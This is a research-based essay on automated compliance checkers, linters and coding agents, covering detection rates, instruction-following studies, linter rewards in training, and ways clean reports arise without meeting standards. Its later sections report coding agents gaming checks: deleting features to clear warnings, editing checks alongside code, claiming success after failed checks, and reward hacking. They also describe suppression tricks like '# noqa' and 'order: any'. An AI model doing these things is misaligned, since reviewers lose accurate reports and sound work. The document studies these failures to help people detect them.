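The page still scored 100. Google's tool later began to catch two of these tricks, as shown in a talk about repeating the experiment (Conffab has a recording with a transcript). Hiding the content from screen readers lowered the score to 95, because the hidden part contained controls that the keyboard could reach. When Matuzović made the keyboard skip those controls, the score returned to 100. The transparent text lowered the score to 94 for poor contrast, but replacing the `opacity` property with a filter that looks much the same restored it to 100.

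The full set of axe-core rules did little better, reporting only that the page had no way to skip repeated content.

The page was built deliberately to get past a checker, so it doesn't show how often ordinary pages with perfect scores are unusable. It doesn't respond to the keyboard and its text is nearly invisible, which plainly breaches WCAG and which a person would notice within seconds. It therefore isn't mainly an example of work that satisfies a standard but defeats its purpose. It got a perfect score because the checker had no rules for some criteria and a gap in its contrast rule.

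Finding work that meets every clause but defeats the standard's purpose takes a different kind of test, run on pages that have passed both automated and careful manual checks. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which blind people ran into problems that the guidelines did not cover. The team behind the British government's website also found such problems and planned to fix them, though WCAG did not require it, according to *How we made GOV.UK more accessible* (2020).

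To measure this gap, a team could ask people with disabilities to complete real tasks on a sample of pages that passed, and record everything that stops them. An expert would then look for the clause that each barrier breaches. If a clause applies, the tool either has no rule for it or has a rule that missed the breach, and a better tool or a more careful reviewer might catch the next case. If no clause applies, even a perfect compliance checker would not flag the barrier.

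### How many bugs static analysers find

Habib and Pradel (2018) ran a similar test on static analysers for code in *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, using three popular bug detectors on 15 Java projects with 594 known bugs. They checked by hand whether each warning that seemed to match a known bug actually pointed to it. Together the tools found 4.5% of the bugs (about 27), and each tool found mostly different bugs from the others.

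*How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019) looked at simpler bugs, which programmers had fixed by changing one statement. SpotBugs, one of the detectors in the earlier study, located about 12% of them. That figure is generous, because any warning on the right line counted as a success. The researchers had also switched on every warning, including low-confidence ones, and SpotBugs produced more than 200 million.

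Many bugs don't break any general rule. Tidy code can still calculate a shop's discounts incorrectly, and a tool would need the shop's pricing policy to find the mistake. But new rules could probably catch many of the bugs that tools now miss. Mehrpour and LaToza (2022) rewrote problems from manual code reviews as rules and estimated that static analysis might detect as many as three quarters of them, according to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023). The estimate assumes that someone writes the rules, many of which might apply to only one project.

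*An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee, 2026) tested CodeQL on versions of 110 Java projects with known vulnerabilities. CodeQL is a security analyser that follows data through a program and warns if something an outsider controls could reach a sensitive operation. The study focused on the ten rules with the most false positives. These rules applied to 81 of the known vulnerabilities and detected seven, or 8.6%. They also produced 19,456 warnings that did not match a known vulnerability.

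Some of those warnings may have pointed to vulnerabilities that nobody had recorded, so Sajadi and colleagues reviewed a sample by hand and collected 500 confirmed false positives. Most had one of three causes:

| Why the warning was wrong | Share |
|---|---|
| The program checked or restricted the data before using it | 37% |
| The code was a test, an offline tool or something else attackers couldn't reach | 29% |
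| Only trusted people could supply the data or see the result | 28% |
| Other causes | 6% |

In one project, CodeQL warned that a name from a web request could reach a function that deletes files. The data did flow that way, but the program first checked the name against a register of known datasets, and CodeQL did not detect that this check made the flow safe.

Sajadi and colleagues then changed the rules to recognise such patterns. The new versions removed 82% of the 500 false positives but also lost 7 of the 56 correct results.

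These 500 cases show why warnings are wrong, but not how often they are. According to *Memoir* (2026), earlier studies found that false-positive rates frequently exceed 50% on real projects. Sajadi and colleagues report that most developers want a rate below 15% to 20%. "False-positive rate" can mean either the share of warnings that are wrong or the share of sound work that the tool flags, and the two can be very different. If a tool flags 1% of 10,000 sound files and also finds ten real breaches, 100 of its 110 warnings, or about 91%, are wrong.

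Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran the largest recent test of whether warnings can distinguish vulnerable code from repaired code, reported in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*. They collected 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 fixed cases from C and C++ projects and counted the warnings that the analysers CodeQL, Infer and Semgrep printed for the files involved in each fix. They summarised the results using AUROC, the chance that a random vulnerable case has more warnings than a random fixed one, with ties counting as half. The scores ranged from 0.495 to 0.526, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

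This is partly because a fix usually repairs one flaw and leaves the rest of the file alone, so warnings about other flaws, real or not, appear both before and after it. The test shows that counting warnings is almost no help in telling whether a particular vulnerability is still there, though the warnings may still have been useful.

Tang and colleagues also found that some clean reports came from analyses that had partly failed. In 79% of the Semgrep cases, the log contained parsing errors or timeouts, although every run reported success. Before measuring what a tool misses, it is worth checking in the log whether the tool read the code at all.

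### What a clean report shows

Suppose a client receives 1,000 pieces of work, and 30% of them contain a serious breach of the standard. A tool flags 40% of the work with a breach and 10% of the sound work:

| | Serious breach | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 70 | 190 |
| Clean report | 180 | 630 | 810 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Of the 810 pieces with a clean report, 180 contain a serious breach, so a clean report lowers the chance of a breach only from 30% to 22%. If the tool flagged 95% of the work with a breach, only 15 faulty pieces would get a clean report, alongside the same 630 sound ones, and the chance would be 15 in 645, or about 2%.

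The general formula is:

```
chance of a breach after a clean report
    = b × (1 − r) / (b × (1 − r) + (1 − b) × (1 − f))

b = share of work with a serious breach
r = share of that work that the tool flags (its recall)
f = share of sound work that the tool flags
```

The result depends heavily on `b`, which the tool's report doesn't include. In each row of this table, the tool flags 10% of the sound work:

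| Chance of a breach beforehand | Recall | Chance after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 3% |
| 30% | 40% | 22% |
| 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 95% | 2% |

With the weaker tool, a clean report on a careful supplier's work is reassuring mainly because the supplier is careful. If the supplier's work is usually faulty, work that gets a clean report still has an even chance of being faulty. To estimate `b`, the client can have experts examine a random sample of the supplier's earlier work.

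If a tool flags sound work as often as faulty work, `r` equals `f` and a clean report doesn't change the probability that the work is sound. The analysers Tang and colleagues tested came close to this.

The recall in the formula has to cover all serious breaches, including breaches of clauses the tool has no rule for. If a tool has rules for half of the serious breaches and catches 80% of those, its recall is 40%, though a vendor could truthfully advertise the 80%. The 40% still doesn't account for work that meets every clause but defeats the clauses' purpose, so the chance that the work is unsatisfactory is higher than the formula gives.

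Published figures usually give the share of breaches that a tool finds, but the formula uses the share of faulty work that it flags. A tool is more likely to flag work that has several breaches. If it has a 40% chance of finding each breach, independently, it has a 78% chance of flagging work with three breaches. In practice the chances aren't independent. For example, axe-core may be unable to detect any of the three keyboard faults on a page.

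The calculation also applies only to the tool's first run. If suppliers fix everything the tool flags and run it again, all 1,000 pieces will pass. Assuming each faulty piece had one serious breach and the repairs worked, 180 of the 1,000 (18%) will still be faulty. The work as a whole has improved, but the final report no longer helps the client tell good work from bad. The share of faulty pieces can be higher if suppliers work to satisfy the checker instead of the standard.

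### Do partial checks still pay?

People usually respond to figures like these by arguing that a partial check is still worth running, because it deals with routine faults and frees reviewers for what only people can judge. In the example, the tool led to the repair of 120 serious breaches before a reviewer looked at the work.

A manual accessibility audit of the British government's website covered only representative pages. According to *How we created a reporting tool to improve the accessibility of GOV.UK* (2021), the site had about half a million pages, more than any team of auditors could have read. Data specialists therefore built a program to search the rest for particular problems. People had to decide which problems mattered before the program could search for them elsewhere.

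The savings are smaller when many warnings are wrong. In the example, 70 of the 190 flagged pieces (37%) are sound, which is about twice the false-alarm rate most developers say they would accept. With a tool like Scanner F, a reviewer would spend nearly all their time dismissing false alarms. This is much less of a problem with axe-core, which has a precision of 90%.

Reviewers also can't safely skip every subject that has an automated rule. Deque's automated tests found 83% of the contrast issues, but auditors found the other 14,981 by hand, more than all the focus-order issues in the same audits. A reviewer who skipped contrast to concentrate on focus order could miss more issues than they gained.

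There is little direct evidence on how reviewers use the time they save. Mishra and colleagues recommend dividing the work between rules, AI agents and professional auditors, but they did not test how this would affect the auditors. After seeing a clean report, people might look harder at what the tool can't check, or they might assume the page is fine. An experiment could test this by giving two groups of auditors the same pages, showing only one group the clean reports, and comparing how many of the remaining breaches each group finds.

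## Giving a standard to coding agents as automated checks

Automated checks can also guide an agent while it is still working. A team has two main ways to get a coding agent to follow a convention. It can describe the convention in an instruction file, which the agent reads at the start of each session, or run a linter on the agent's code and pass the warnings back to the agent.

Instruction files for coding agents are usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, looked for them in 22,854 popular, active projects on GitHub. About 26% of the projects had one, rising to 60% among the 89 most popular. Among projects with instructions, the median length was 818 words. Roughly three quarters of these projects had rules on code conventions, but this share is uncertain because language models sorted the rules by subject and a human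 reviewer often disagreed with them.

### How often agents follow written instructions

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared 621 versions of real instruction files with the code in 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents made while those versions were in force.

The researchers then tried to turn each instruction into a script that could check a commit. If a file told agents to write method names in camelCase, the script would examine the method names in the changed files. For each instruction, a language model wrote ten candidate scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, with one commit in each pair following the instruction and the other breaking it. The researchers accepted a script if it handled at least two pairs correctly and another script largely agreed with it. Most instructions dropped out along the way:

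| Stage | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| Found in the files | 14,902 |
| Stated explicitly | 10,324 |
| Describes a concrete action | 8,726 |
| Leaves a trace in the changed files | 6,552 |
| Has an accepted script | 4,123 |
| Applies to at least one commit | 2,053 |

"Run the linter before committing" fails at the fourth stage, because nothing in the finished code shows whether the agent did it.

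Agents followed 54% of the 2,053 remaining instructions in every commit checked, 37% in none, and only 8% in some. Small samples explain part of this split. The median instruction applied to three commits, and a quarter applied to just one, so those could only score 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five commits, 86% were still followed in every commit or in none.

Faulty scripts may explain more of the split. The researchers inspected 94 accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71%) correctly checked their instruction. The most common fault was to treat an example in the file, such as a particular file name, as a requirement. Such a script can fail every commit, however well the agent followed the instruction. Other scripts passed anything in which they found no violation, which can produce a perfect score. Checking more commits doesn't remove these errors, because a faulty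 script repeats them.

Even so, if agents ignore some instructions completely, a reviewer who sees that an agent followed five instructions still has little evidence that it followed the sixth.

The study also can't show that the files caused the behaviour, since an agent might use camelCase anyway. Two experiments avoided this problem by using an instruction that no agent would follow by chance, to put the comment `@tracked` in every function it wrote or changed. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 sessions of Anthropic's agent Claude Code. Without the instruction, the comment never appeared. With it, the main model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, added the comment to 60% to 68% of functions. The length of the file (from 25 to 500 lines), the instruction's position in it and a contradictory instruction elsewhere made no detectable difference.

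The task mattered more, with the model complying in 71% of functions when building an analytics page but only 45% when reworking an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session, with the odds of compliance dropping by an average of 5.6% with each additional function. McMillan noticed this trend only during the analysis, and one of the three longer tasks showed no steady decline, so the trend needs confirming.

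Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, used newer models and varied the wording of the instruction across 86 tasks. They counted a session as compliant only if every new or changed function had the comment:

| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment..." | 78% | 72% | 7% |
| The same, with a reason | 77% | 49% | 20% |
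| "If you add or modify a function, add..." | 64% | 36% | 1% |
| "Never add or modify a function without..." | 71% | 17% | 0.4% |

A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, never got above 1.3%. The conditional wording did worse than the direct one with all three models in the table, but only one sentence represented each style, so the exact words may matter as much as the style. The differences between models are much larger, so a team that switches to another agent can't assume its old instruction file will work as well.

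### When the rules add up

A coding standard has many rules, and models follow each one less reliably as the number grows. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) fits a simple formula to the average results of 15 models:

```
share of constraints met = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

k = number of constraints given at once
```

The formula gives 72% with one constraint and about 35% with ten. Some models do far better than this average, losing only about 2% of their performance with each added constraint, while the worst loses 28%.

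Software requirements also depend on each other, as when one step must follow another or one requirement takes priority over another. *ANCHOR* (2026) tested coding agents on such linked requirements. As the number of links rose from one to four, the share that agents respected fell from 54% to 44% in one agent program and from 53% to 40% in another. When agents got priorities wrong, they tended to make the most direct fix and neglect the engineering requirement that should have come first. The tasks with more links may also have been harder in other ways, which could explain part of the drop.

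Long sessions are a particular problem for prohibitions. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at the fifth turn but only 20% at the twenty-fifth, though it kept following an instruction to include an incident number throughout. Not every model showed this pattern. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) found that agents' compliance with rules in a project's files declined less over successive turns than their compliance with rules in the user's messages, so a lasting convention belongs in a file. For many prohibitions, a linter is better still because it can search for a forbidden pattern equally thoroughly throughout a session.

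### Lint leakage

Many instruction files use space on rules that a linter could check. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) calls this "lint leakage", which it defines as including rules that linters, formatters or other static analysis tools already check. (A formatter is a program that rewrites code in a standard layout.) Typical examples are rules on indentation, line length, naming and import order.

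The researchers used a language model to check the instruction files of 100 popular projects for lint leakage. It flagged 62 files, and a researcher confirmed 58 of them. One file, from Google's Agent Development Kit for Python, included instructions for agents to indent by two spaces and keep lines to 80 characters. The project later moved its style guide to a separate file that agents load only when they need it.

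The language model saw only the instruction files, not each project's linter settings, so although the 58 files contain the kind of rules linters usually check, some of the projects may not have had a linter checking them. For those projects, it makes sense to switch on the linter rule before deleting the written instruction.

dos Santos and colleagues argue that such rules cost money, because the model has to process them in every session, and distract the agent from more important instructions. The first point is clearly true. McMillan's experiment gives less support to the second, since a file of 500 lines worked about as well as one of 25, though that was for a single simple instruction. Duplication causes another problem when the two copies differ. If the prose allows lines of 100 characters and the linter allows 80, an agent that follows the instructions will get warnings for it.

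Some rules may still be worth telling the agent in advance, even if an automated check covers them. An agent that knows about a restriction on the project's structure can plan for it, while one that learns of it from a warning may have to rewrite several files. Indentation doesn't need planning, because a formatter can correct it automatically.

### From warning to repair

When a linter works alongside an agent, the process usually goes like this:

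1. The agent edits a file.
2. The linter runs, either because the agent starts it or because the surrounding software runs it after every edit.
3. The software adds the linter's output to the agent's context, which is the text the model reads before choosing its next action.
4. The agent changes the code and the linter runs again. This continues until the report is clean or the agent reaches a limit on time or attempts.

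Suppose a project has a rule that the code for its screens must not query the database directly. The agent writes a page that does, and the linter prints:

```
ui/orders.py:3  Import of "database" is not allowed here.
```

The agent now knows what is wrong but not what to do about it. It might move the import into a helper file that the rule doesn't cover, which would clear the warning and leave the page just as dependent on the database. A better message would include the repair:

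```
ui/orders.py:3  Screens must not query the database. Add a function
                to service/orders.py that returns the orders, and
                call that function here.
```

A check's error message works like a line in an instruction file, except that the agent reads it only when it is relevant, together with the exact place to change. The message can therefore be long without taking up space in sessions where it isn't needed.

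The wording of the linter's message can also affect whether a repair serves the purpose of the standard. In the `save` function, logging the exception, as is usually advised, clears the warning but still hides the failed write from the calling code. A team could write its own message that is much closer to OpenSSF's clause: "The caller must find out that the write failed. Recover from the error or raise it again." The linter still can't confirm that the agent followed this advice.

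### OpenAI's million lines of Codex code

The OpenAI team that built a product with no handwritten code relied heavily on this loop. According to Lopopolo, the team first put everything in one large AGENTS.md file. The file crowded out the task and the relevant code, went out of date quickly, and was hard to check automatically. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to more detailed documents. Linters check that those documents are up to date and correctly linked.

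Other linters check the code. Each business area of the product has a fixed set of layers, from data types to the user interface, and the linters enforce that code depends on other layers in only one direction. They also enforce rules on file size, data type names and structured logging. The linters are custom, so the team could write their error messages as repair instructions for Codex. When a written convention proves insufficient, the team turns it into a linter rule.

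The team leaves many other decisions to the agent. For example, Codex must check the structure of data as it enters the system, but it can choose how. Lopopolo accepts that the resulting code doesn't always match human taste, as long as it is correct, maintainable and clear to future agents.

This shows that a small team can build a working product this way. Three engineers began the project, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the result. How much the linters contributed is unclear, because Lopopolo reports neither a comparison without them nor a count of the breaches they found or missed. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in reporting good results, because it sells Codex.

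Codex wrote both the code and the linters. If it misunderstood a layering rule, it could make the same mistake in both, and the linter would not report it. A person can guard against this by testing each linter on code known to break the rule, as with the building checks that agents wrote.

The linters alone didn't keep the code tidy. Codex copied patterns already in the project, including poor ones, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They later gave the job to background agents that search for departures from the project's principles and propose repairs. After five months, Lopopolo wrote that the team did not yet know how well such a codebase would keep its structure over years.

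*SlopCodeBench* (2026) had agents extend their own programs in several stages, and the structure of the code deteriorated in 77% of the runs. Better prompts reduced the initial deterioration by up to 62% but did not stop the decline. A limit on file size or a ban on certain dependencies would prevent some of this damage, but a program can get steadily harder to understand without breaking either rule.

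### What static analysis finds in agents' commits

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,579 commits from 6,299 ordinary GitHub repositories (projects stored with their history). Each commit carried an explicit sign that one of five AI coding tools had written it or helped write it. The researchers ran Pylint, ESLint and the security analyser Semgrep on the changed files before and after each commit. They counted an issue as new if it appeared only in the second run, on a line the commit had changed.

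| Type of issue | New issues | Share | Commits affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 |
| All | 484,366 | 100% | 27,677 |

Code smells are signs that code will be hard to maintain, such as unused variables. The most common smell was an exception handler that catches too many kinds of error, with 41,374 cases. In one project, Claude Code wrote a handler that contained only `pass`, the same fault as in `save`. It was fixed within hours.

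About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, ranging from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. Those commits introduced an average of 17 or 18 issues each. The other 91% may also contain faults, because these tools miss many.

The tools' commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but they introduced more correctness issues than they fixed and about one and a half times as many security issues as they fixed. This is consistent with agents being good at routine tidying and weaker at repairs that depend on how the rest of the program behaves.

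Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the issues they could track were still in the latest version of the project. The share was 21% for issues less than three months old and 23% for those more than nine months old. Many issues therefore seem to either disappear early or stay for a long time, although the older and newer commits may differ in other ways. The researchers counted an issue as gone if someone had deleted the whole file, so not every disappearance was a deliberate repair.

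Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 reported issues and judged 86% to be real. They also found that the automatic decision on whether an issue had survived was right about 85% of the time. With these error rates, the broad findings still hold, but small differences between tools are unreliable.

The study can't show whether AI tools write worse code than people, because it has no matched human baseline. Nine per cent could be better or worse than human programmers would manage on the same tasks. The persistence figure also lacks a baseline, and earlier research found that code smells written by people last a long time too. A fair comparison would need to run the same tools on human and AI commits of similar size and purpose from the same projects. Liu and colleagues explain that this is hard to set up because programmers can use AI without leaving a trace, and commits labelled as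 AI may include human edits.

*SlopCodeBench* compares its agents' code with 473 human-written Python repositories. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose, and its structure had deteriorated twice as much. But the agents were working through benchmark exercises, while the repositories were real projects, so this isn't a matched baseline either.

Liu and colleagues also don't separate projects that gave agents linter warnings from those that didn't. Their figures show that faults a linter can detect reach real projects and often stay there, but not how many of those faults a feedback loop would prevent. An experiment could measure this by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without the warnings.

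### Linter scores as a training reward

Developers can also use linter output earlier, when training the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, compared several ways of scoring code. One used the overall score that Pylint gives a program, from 0 to 10:

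```
reward = Pylint score / 10
```

The reward applied only to code that Python could parse. A program with a Pylint score of 8.5 received 0.85, whether or not it solved the problem.

The usual alternative to rewarding a model for its linter scores is to run its programs and reward it for the share of tests they pass. This measures correct behaviour more directly but gives little guidance on hard problems. If a model writes eight programs for a problem and they all fail every test, each gets a reward of zero, so training can't favour one over another. Their Pylint scores might still range from 5 to 9. Favouring the higher scores could steer the model away from real mistakes, such as undefined names, or merely towards wrong programs with better style.

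Ouyang and colleagues trained four small models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on hard programming problems. They then measured the share of problems each model solved in two standard benchmarks:

| Model | HumanEval: before | Pylint reward | Test reward | MBPP: before | Pylint reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 88.4% | 85.4% | 91.5% | 82.5% | 86.2% | 85.2% |
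| Seed-Coder | 84.8% | 85.4% | 84.8% | 85.2% | 86.8% | 86.2% |
| DiffuCoder | 65.2% | 67.7% | 59.1% | 70.1% | 72.5% | 72.0% |
| Dream-Coder | 70.1% | 73.8% | 68.3% | 76.5% | 78.6% | 78.0% |

The Pylint reward raised Qwen2.5-Coder's MBPP score but lowered its HumanEval score. On a version of HumanEval with more demanding tests, the model's score fell from 84.1% to 78.7%. The other three models improved on both benchmarks in the table, mostly by small amounts. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so Seed-Coder's gain there is one extra problem solved. The researchers also used a single random seed, so some of these differences could be chance.

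Training with the Pylint reward was faster, since running the tests roughly doubled the training time for Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking is a strong alternative to tests. The results support using it as a fast extra signal, but they are too small and mixed to show that it can generally replace tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers and recommends test results as the main reward wherever tests are available, with other signals in support.

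Rewarding a model for passing a weaker check can make its code worse. When Ouyang and colleagues rewarded DiffuCoder only for writing code that Python could parse, its HumanEval score fell from 65.2% to 49.4%. A model can earn the full reward with a valid program that does nothing useful.

Training a model on a linter's score also makes that linter less useful for checking the model's work later. Once a model has learned to write code that Pylint rates highly, a high rating does little to distinguish its sound programs from its faulty ones. A reviewer would learn more from tests or from an analyser not used in training.

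### Which conventions to enforce, and when

A convention is a good candidate for a linter if a tool can reliably tell whether code follows it and a warning almost always means the code should change. The second condition matters more with agents than with people. A programmer can recognise a false alarm and ignore it, but an agent told to clear every warning may rewrite correct code. Rules that often raise false alarms should go to a reviewer instead.

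| Convention | How to apply it | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Layout and import order | Formatter | After each edit |
| Naming and banned functions | Linter with repair instructions | After each edit |
| Dependencies between layers | Linter, plus a short explanation in the instruction file | After each edit and on the whole project |
| Flow of data between files | Static analyser | At the end of the task |
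| "Run the tests before finishing" | A server that runs the tests itself | Before accepting the change |
| "Tell the caller when an operation fails" | Prose with a reason, plus tests | Tests at the end of the task, then review |

Some conventions will have to stay as prose. Tsuchida and colleagues' results suggest writing these as direct instructions and avoiding "if" where possible. Giving the exact command for running the linter also helps, since research cited by Voria and colleagues found that agents use a tool far more often when the instruction file names it. A team could then check samples of the agent's work against each written instruction separately. If the agent keeps breaking an instruction that a program could check, the team can turn it into an automated rule, as OpenAI's engineers do.

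Checks that finish within seconds can run after every edit, when the agent has changed little and can easily find the cause of a warning. But some rules, such as a ban on unused imports, should wait until the agent has finished the file, because it may add an import in one edit and the code that uses it in the next. Slower analyses that read the whole project fit better at the end of the task.

In an old project, the linter should at first report only new breaches on the lines the agent has changed. Otherwise a request to fix one function could lead the agent to rewrite hundreds of others, leaving the reviewer with far more to read.

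Before anyone accepts the change, the full set of checks should run once more on a server whose settings the agent can't edit. The agent may have skipped the linter or silenced a warning, and a late fix to one file may have broken a rule in another.

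## How a clean report can be obtained without meeting the standard

A final run on a protected server can confirm that a checker has no open warnings, but it can't show how the warnings went away. Someone may have repaired the work, or may have changed something else that affects the result:

| What changes | Before | After | What a reviewer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressions | `except Exception:` | `except Exception:  # noqa` | A new comment beside the code |
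| The checker's settings | A rule is on | The rule is off | An edit to a settings file |
| The set of checked files | `orders.py` is in a checked folder | `orders.py` is in an excluded folder | A moved file, or fewer files in the log |
| The code | `order: Order` | `order: any` | An edit that looks like a repair |
| The feature | A new file breaks a rule | The file is gone | Something the client asked for is missing |
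| Declared data | A 6 m² room is a bedroom | The same room is a store | A new label on an unchanged room |

In Python, a `# noqa` comment makes linters such as Ruff and flake8 ignore the line it is on. Adding a code, as in `# noqa: BLE001`, suppresses only that rule, which is Ruff's rule against handlers that catch every exception. Suppressions use fixed words like these, so a reviewer can find new ones by searching.

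Searching the code for suppressions won't find a rule that someone has switched off for the whole project. *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) examined 1,425 Java projects that use the analyser FindBugs or its successor, SpotBugs, and found 5,139 suppressing entries in settings files but only 2,329 in the code. A reviewer should therefore compare the checker's settings, and the number of files it read, with those of an earlier run.

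Agents sometimes change code and the pipeline that checks it in the same edit. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) points out that passing the checks then gives no independent assurance that the code meets the standard. Even so, between 43% and 56% of agents' changes that modified both application code and infrastructure were merged without human review.

An agent can also misreport the result without changing the work or the checker. *AgentLens* (2026) found unverifiable or overstated claims about validation in 13 of 32 reviews of coding agents' work. One agent claimed success after a formatting check and a build-rule check had failed. Reading the checker's log instead of the agent's summary is enough to catch this.

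### Rewriting the code until the warning disappears

Bandit's rule B110 warns only about a lone `pass`, so almost any other statement in the exception handler clears the warning. Here are four handlers for the `save` function, which writes to a database:

| Body of the handler | B110 | Does the calling code learn that the write failed? |
|---|---|---|
| `pass` | Warning | No |
| `...` | Clean | No |
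| `logging.exception("Write failed")` | Clean | No |
| `raise` | Clean | Yes |

The three dots are a Python expression that does nothing, so the second handler behaves exactly like the first. Logging leaves a message that somebody may read, but of the three handlers that get a clean report, only `raise` can meet OpenSSF's clause.

Type checkers have a similar weakness. TypeScript is a version of JavaScript in which programmers declare what kind of data each variable holds, and its compiler warns about code that doesn't fit the declaration:

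```typescript
function total(order: Order) {
    return order.price * order.amount;  // warning: Order has no "amount"
}
```

The field should have been `quantity`. If someone changes `order: Order` to `order: any`, the compiler stops checking how the function uses `order`, and the warning disappears. The function still reads a field that doesn't exist, so it returns JavaScript's "not a number" value instead of a total.

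An accessibility checker issues a warning when a sales chart on a web page has no text alternative. Adding `alt=""` clears the warning, because an empty text alternative marks an image as decorative. Screen readers then skip the chart, so a blind user doesn't know it is there.

Rewrites like these are harder to notice than the other changes because they contain no fixed words to search for and the same edit is often correct elsewhere. For example, logging an error is enough when nothing depends on the failed operation, and `alt=""` is right for a decorative border. To judge the edit, a reviewer has to know the purpose of the clause and what the surrounding code requires. The edit also removes the warning that would have led the reviewer to the fault, whereas a suppression stays beside it.

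*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) describes an experiment in which even the scoring program missed some of these rewrites. Wynter planted faults in pull requests (proposed sets of changes) for ten open-source projects and had agents repair them. The scoring program accepted a repair if the planted fault was gone and every newly added file still contained code. Wynter then inspected the accepted repairs and found 21 (out of 202 in Python) in which the agent had removed the new feature from inside its file. The planted fault in these cases was an import that broke the project's layering rule. The agents satisfied the rule by deleting the data check that needed the import, and they didn't put the check anywhere else.

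AI reviewers also have difficulty detecting this kind of change. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested whether language models could detect cheating in 517 artificial coding sessions, about half of them honest. The best model, GPT-5.2, reached an F1 of 63% when it could compare several sessions and 45% when it saw one at a time. Models were worse at detecting cheats that depended on the meaning of the code than those visible in its form, while human reviewers did well on both. Newer models may do better, and real cheats may look different from the model-generated ones in this study.

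### Relabelling a room

A building checker relies on the information entered in the model, so someone can clear a warning without changing the layout. For example, if the building code requires habitable rooms to be at least 6.5 m², a designer can relabel a 6 m² bedroom as a "store". The rule then no longer applies, and the model passes.

The change may be honest, because the designer may really have given up the bedroom. A reviewer can check whether the rest of the model fits the new label. A "store" with a large window, a wardrobe and a bed is probably still a bedroom. A program can also compare two versions of the model and list every room whose label changed while its shape and contents stayed the same. The same comparison works for other declared facts that decide which rules apply, such as the class of the building.

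### How often programmers suppress warnings, and why

Programmers were silencing warnings long before agents arrived. Hu and colleagues counted 7,357 suppressions in 46 popular Python projects that use Pylint, about 1.1 for every 1,000 lines of code. Fourteen of the projects had none, while one, salt, had 3,200.

The number of suppressions in a project generally grew over time. The buildbot project, for example, started with none and had 157 in the latest version studied. Sudden increases usually came when developers tried to deal with all their warnings, fixing some and suppressing the rest.

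Counting suppressions is a poor way to estimate how many breaches they hide. Hu and colleagues studied ten of the projects in detail and found that 50.8% of the 1,873 suppressions in them hid no warning. Often someone had fixed the fault but left the suppression comment in place. Another 99 had no effect because Pylint had renamed the rule they referred to.

An old suppression may hide a new warning that nobody has considered. Among 1,537 suppression histories, Hu and colleagues found 59 in which this had probably happened, affecting at least 184 warnings. In one test file, a suppression near the top hid three warnings at first and later another 56, all of them more than 250 lines further down. In 36 of the 59 cases, the change that led to the extra warnings was made by someone other than the person who had added the suppression. A reviewer who searches only the latest change for new suppressions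 would miss all of these cases.

Hu and colleagues also looked for the reasons behind suppressions, using project histories, replies from developers and reports by students who had to justify every warning they left unfixed. The overall figures hide a large difference between the professional and student projects, which shows up when the Python projects are counted separately:

| Reason | All 459 warnings | 206 warnings in open-source Python projects |
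|---|---|---|
| False positive | 34% | 31% |
| The developer agreed with the warning but chose not to fix it | 27% | 49% |
| Unsuitable checker settings | 21% | 0% |
| Misleading message | 7% | 6% |
| Fault in somebody else's code | 6% | 4% |
| Unknown | 5% | 11% |

False positives are the most common reason overall, but in the Python projects developers more often understood the warning and chose not to fix the code. Most of those decisions concerned the project's own conventions. One developer kept a function name that broke Pylint's naming rule because it matched the name used in an outside library. The Python figures come from only a few dozen commits, and the researchers inferred many of the reasons, so the exact shares are uncertain.

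In their larger sample of Java projects, Liargkovas and colleagues found that only a small share of suppressions were for false positives. Many of the others added technical debt, shortcuts that make later work harder.

Suppressing warnings is a normal part of using a linter and isn't misconduct in itself. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that first decides whether a warning is correct, then either repairs the code or suppresses the warning. Its instructions favour a comment that covers one line over an annotation that could silence a rule for a whole class, including code added later. But the one-line comment silences every rule on that line.

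A suppression is a problem when it hides a real breach that nobody has agreed to accept. A reviewer has to read the code beside the suppression to find out whether it does.

### Cases and rates for agents

No published study appears to report how often coding agents suppress linter warnings. The evidence is limited to a few individual cases and some rates for related behaviour.

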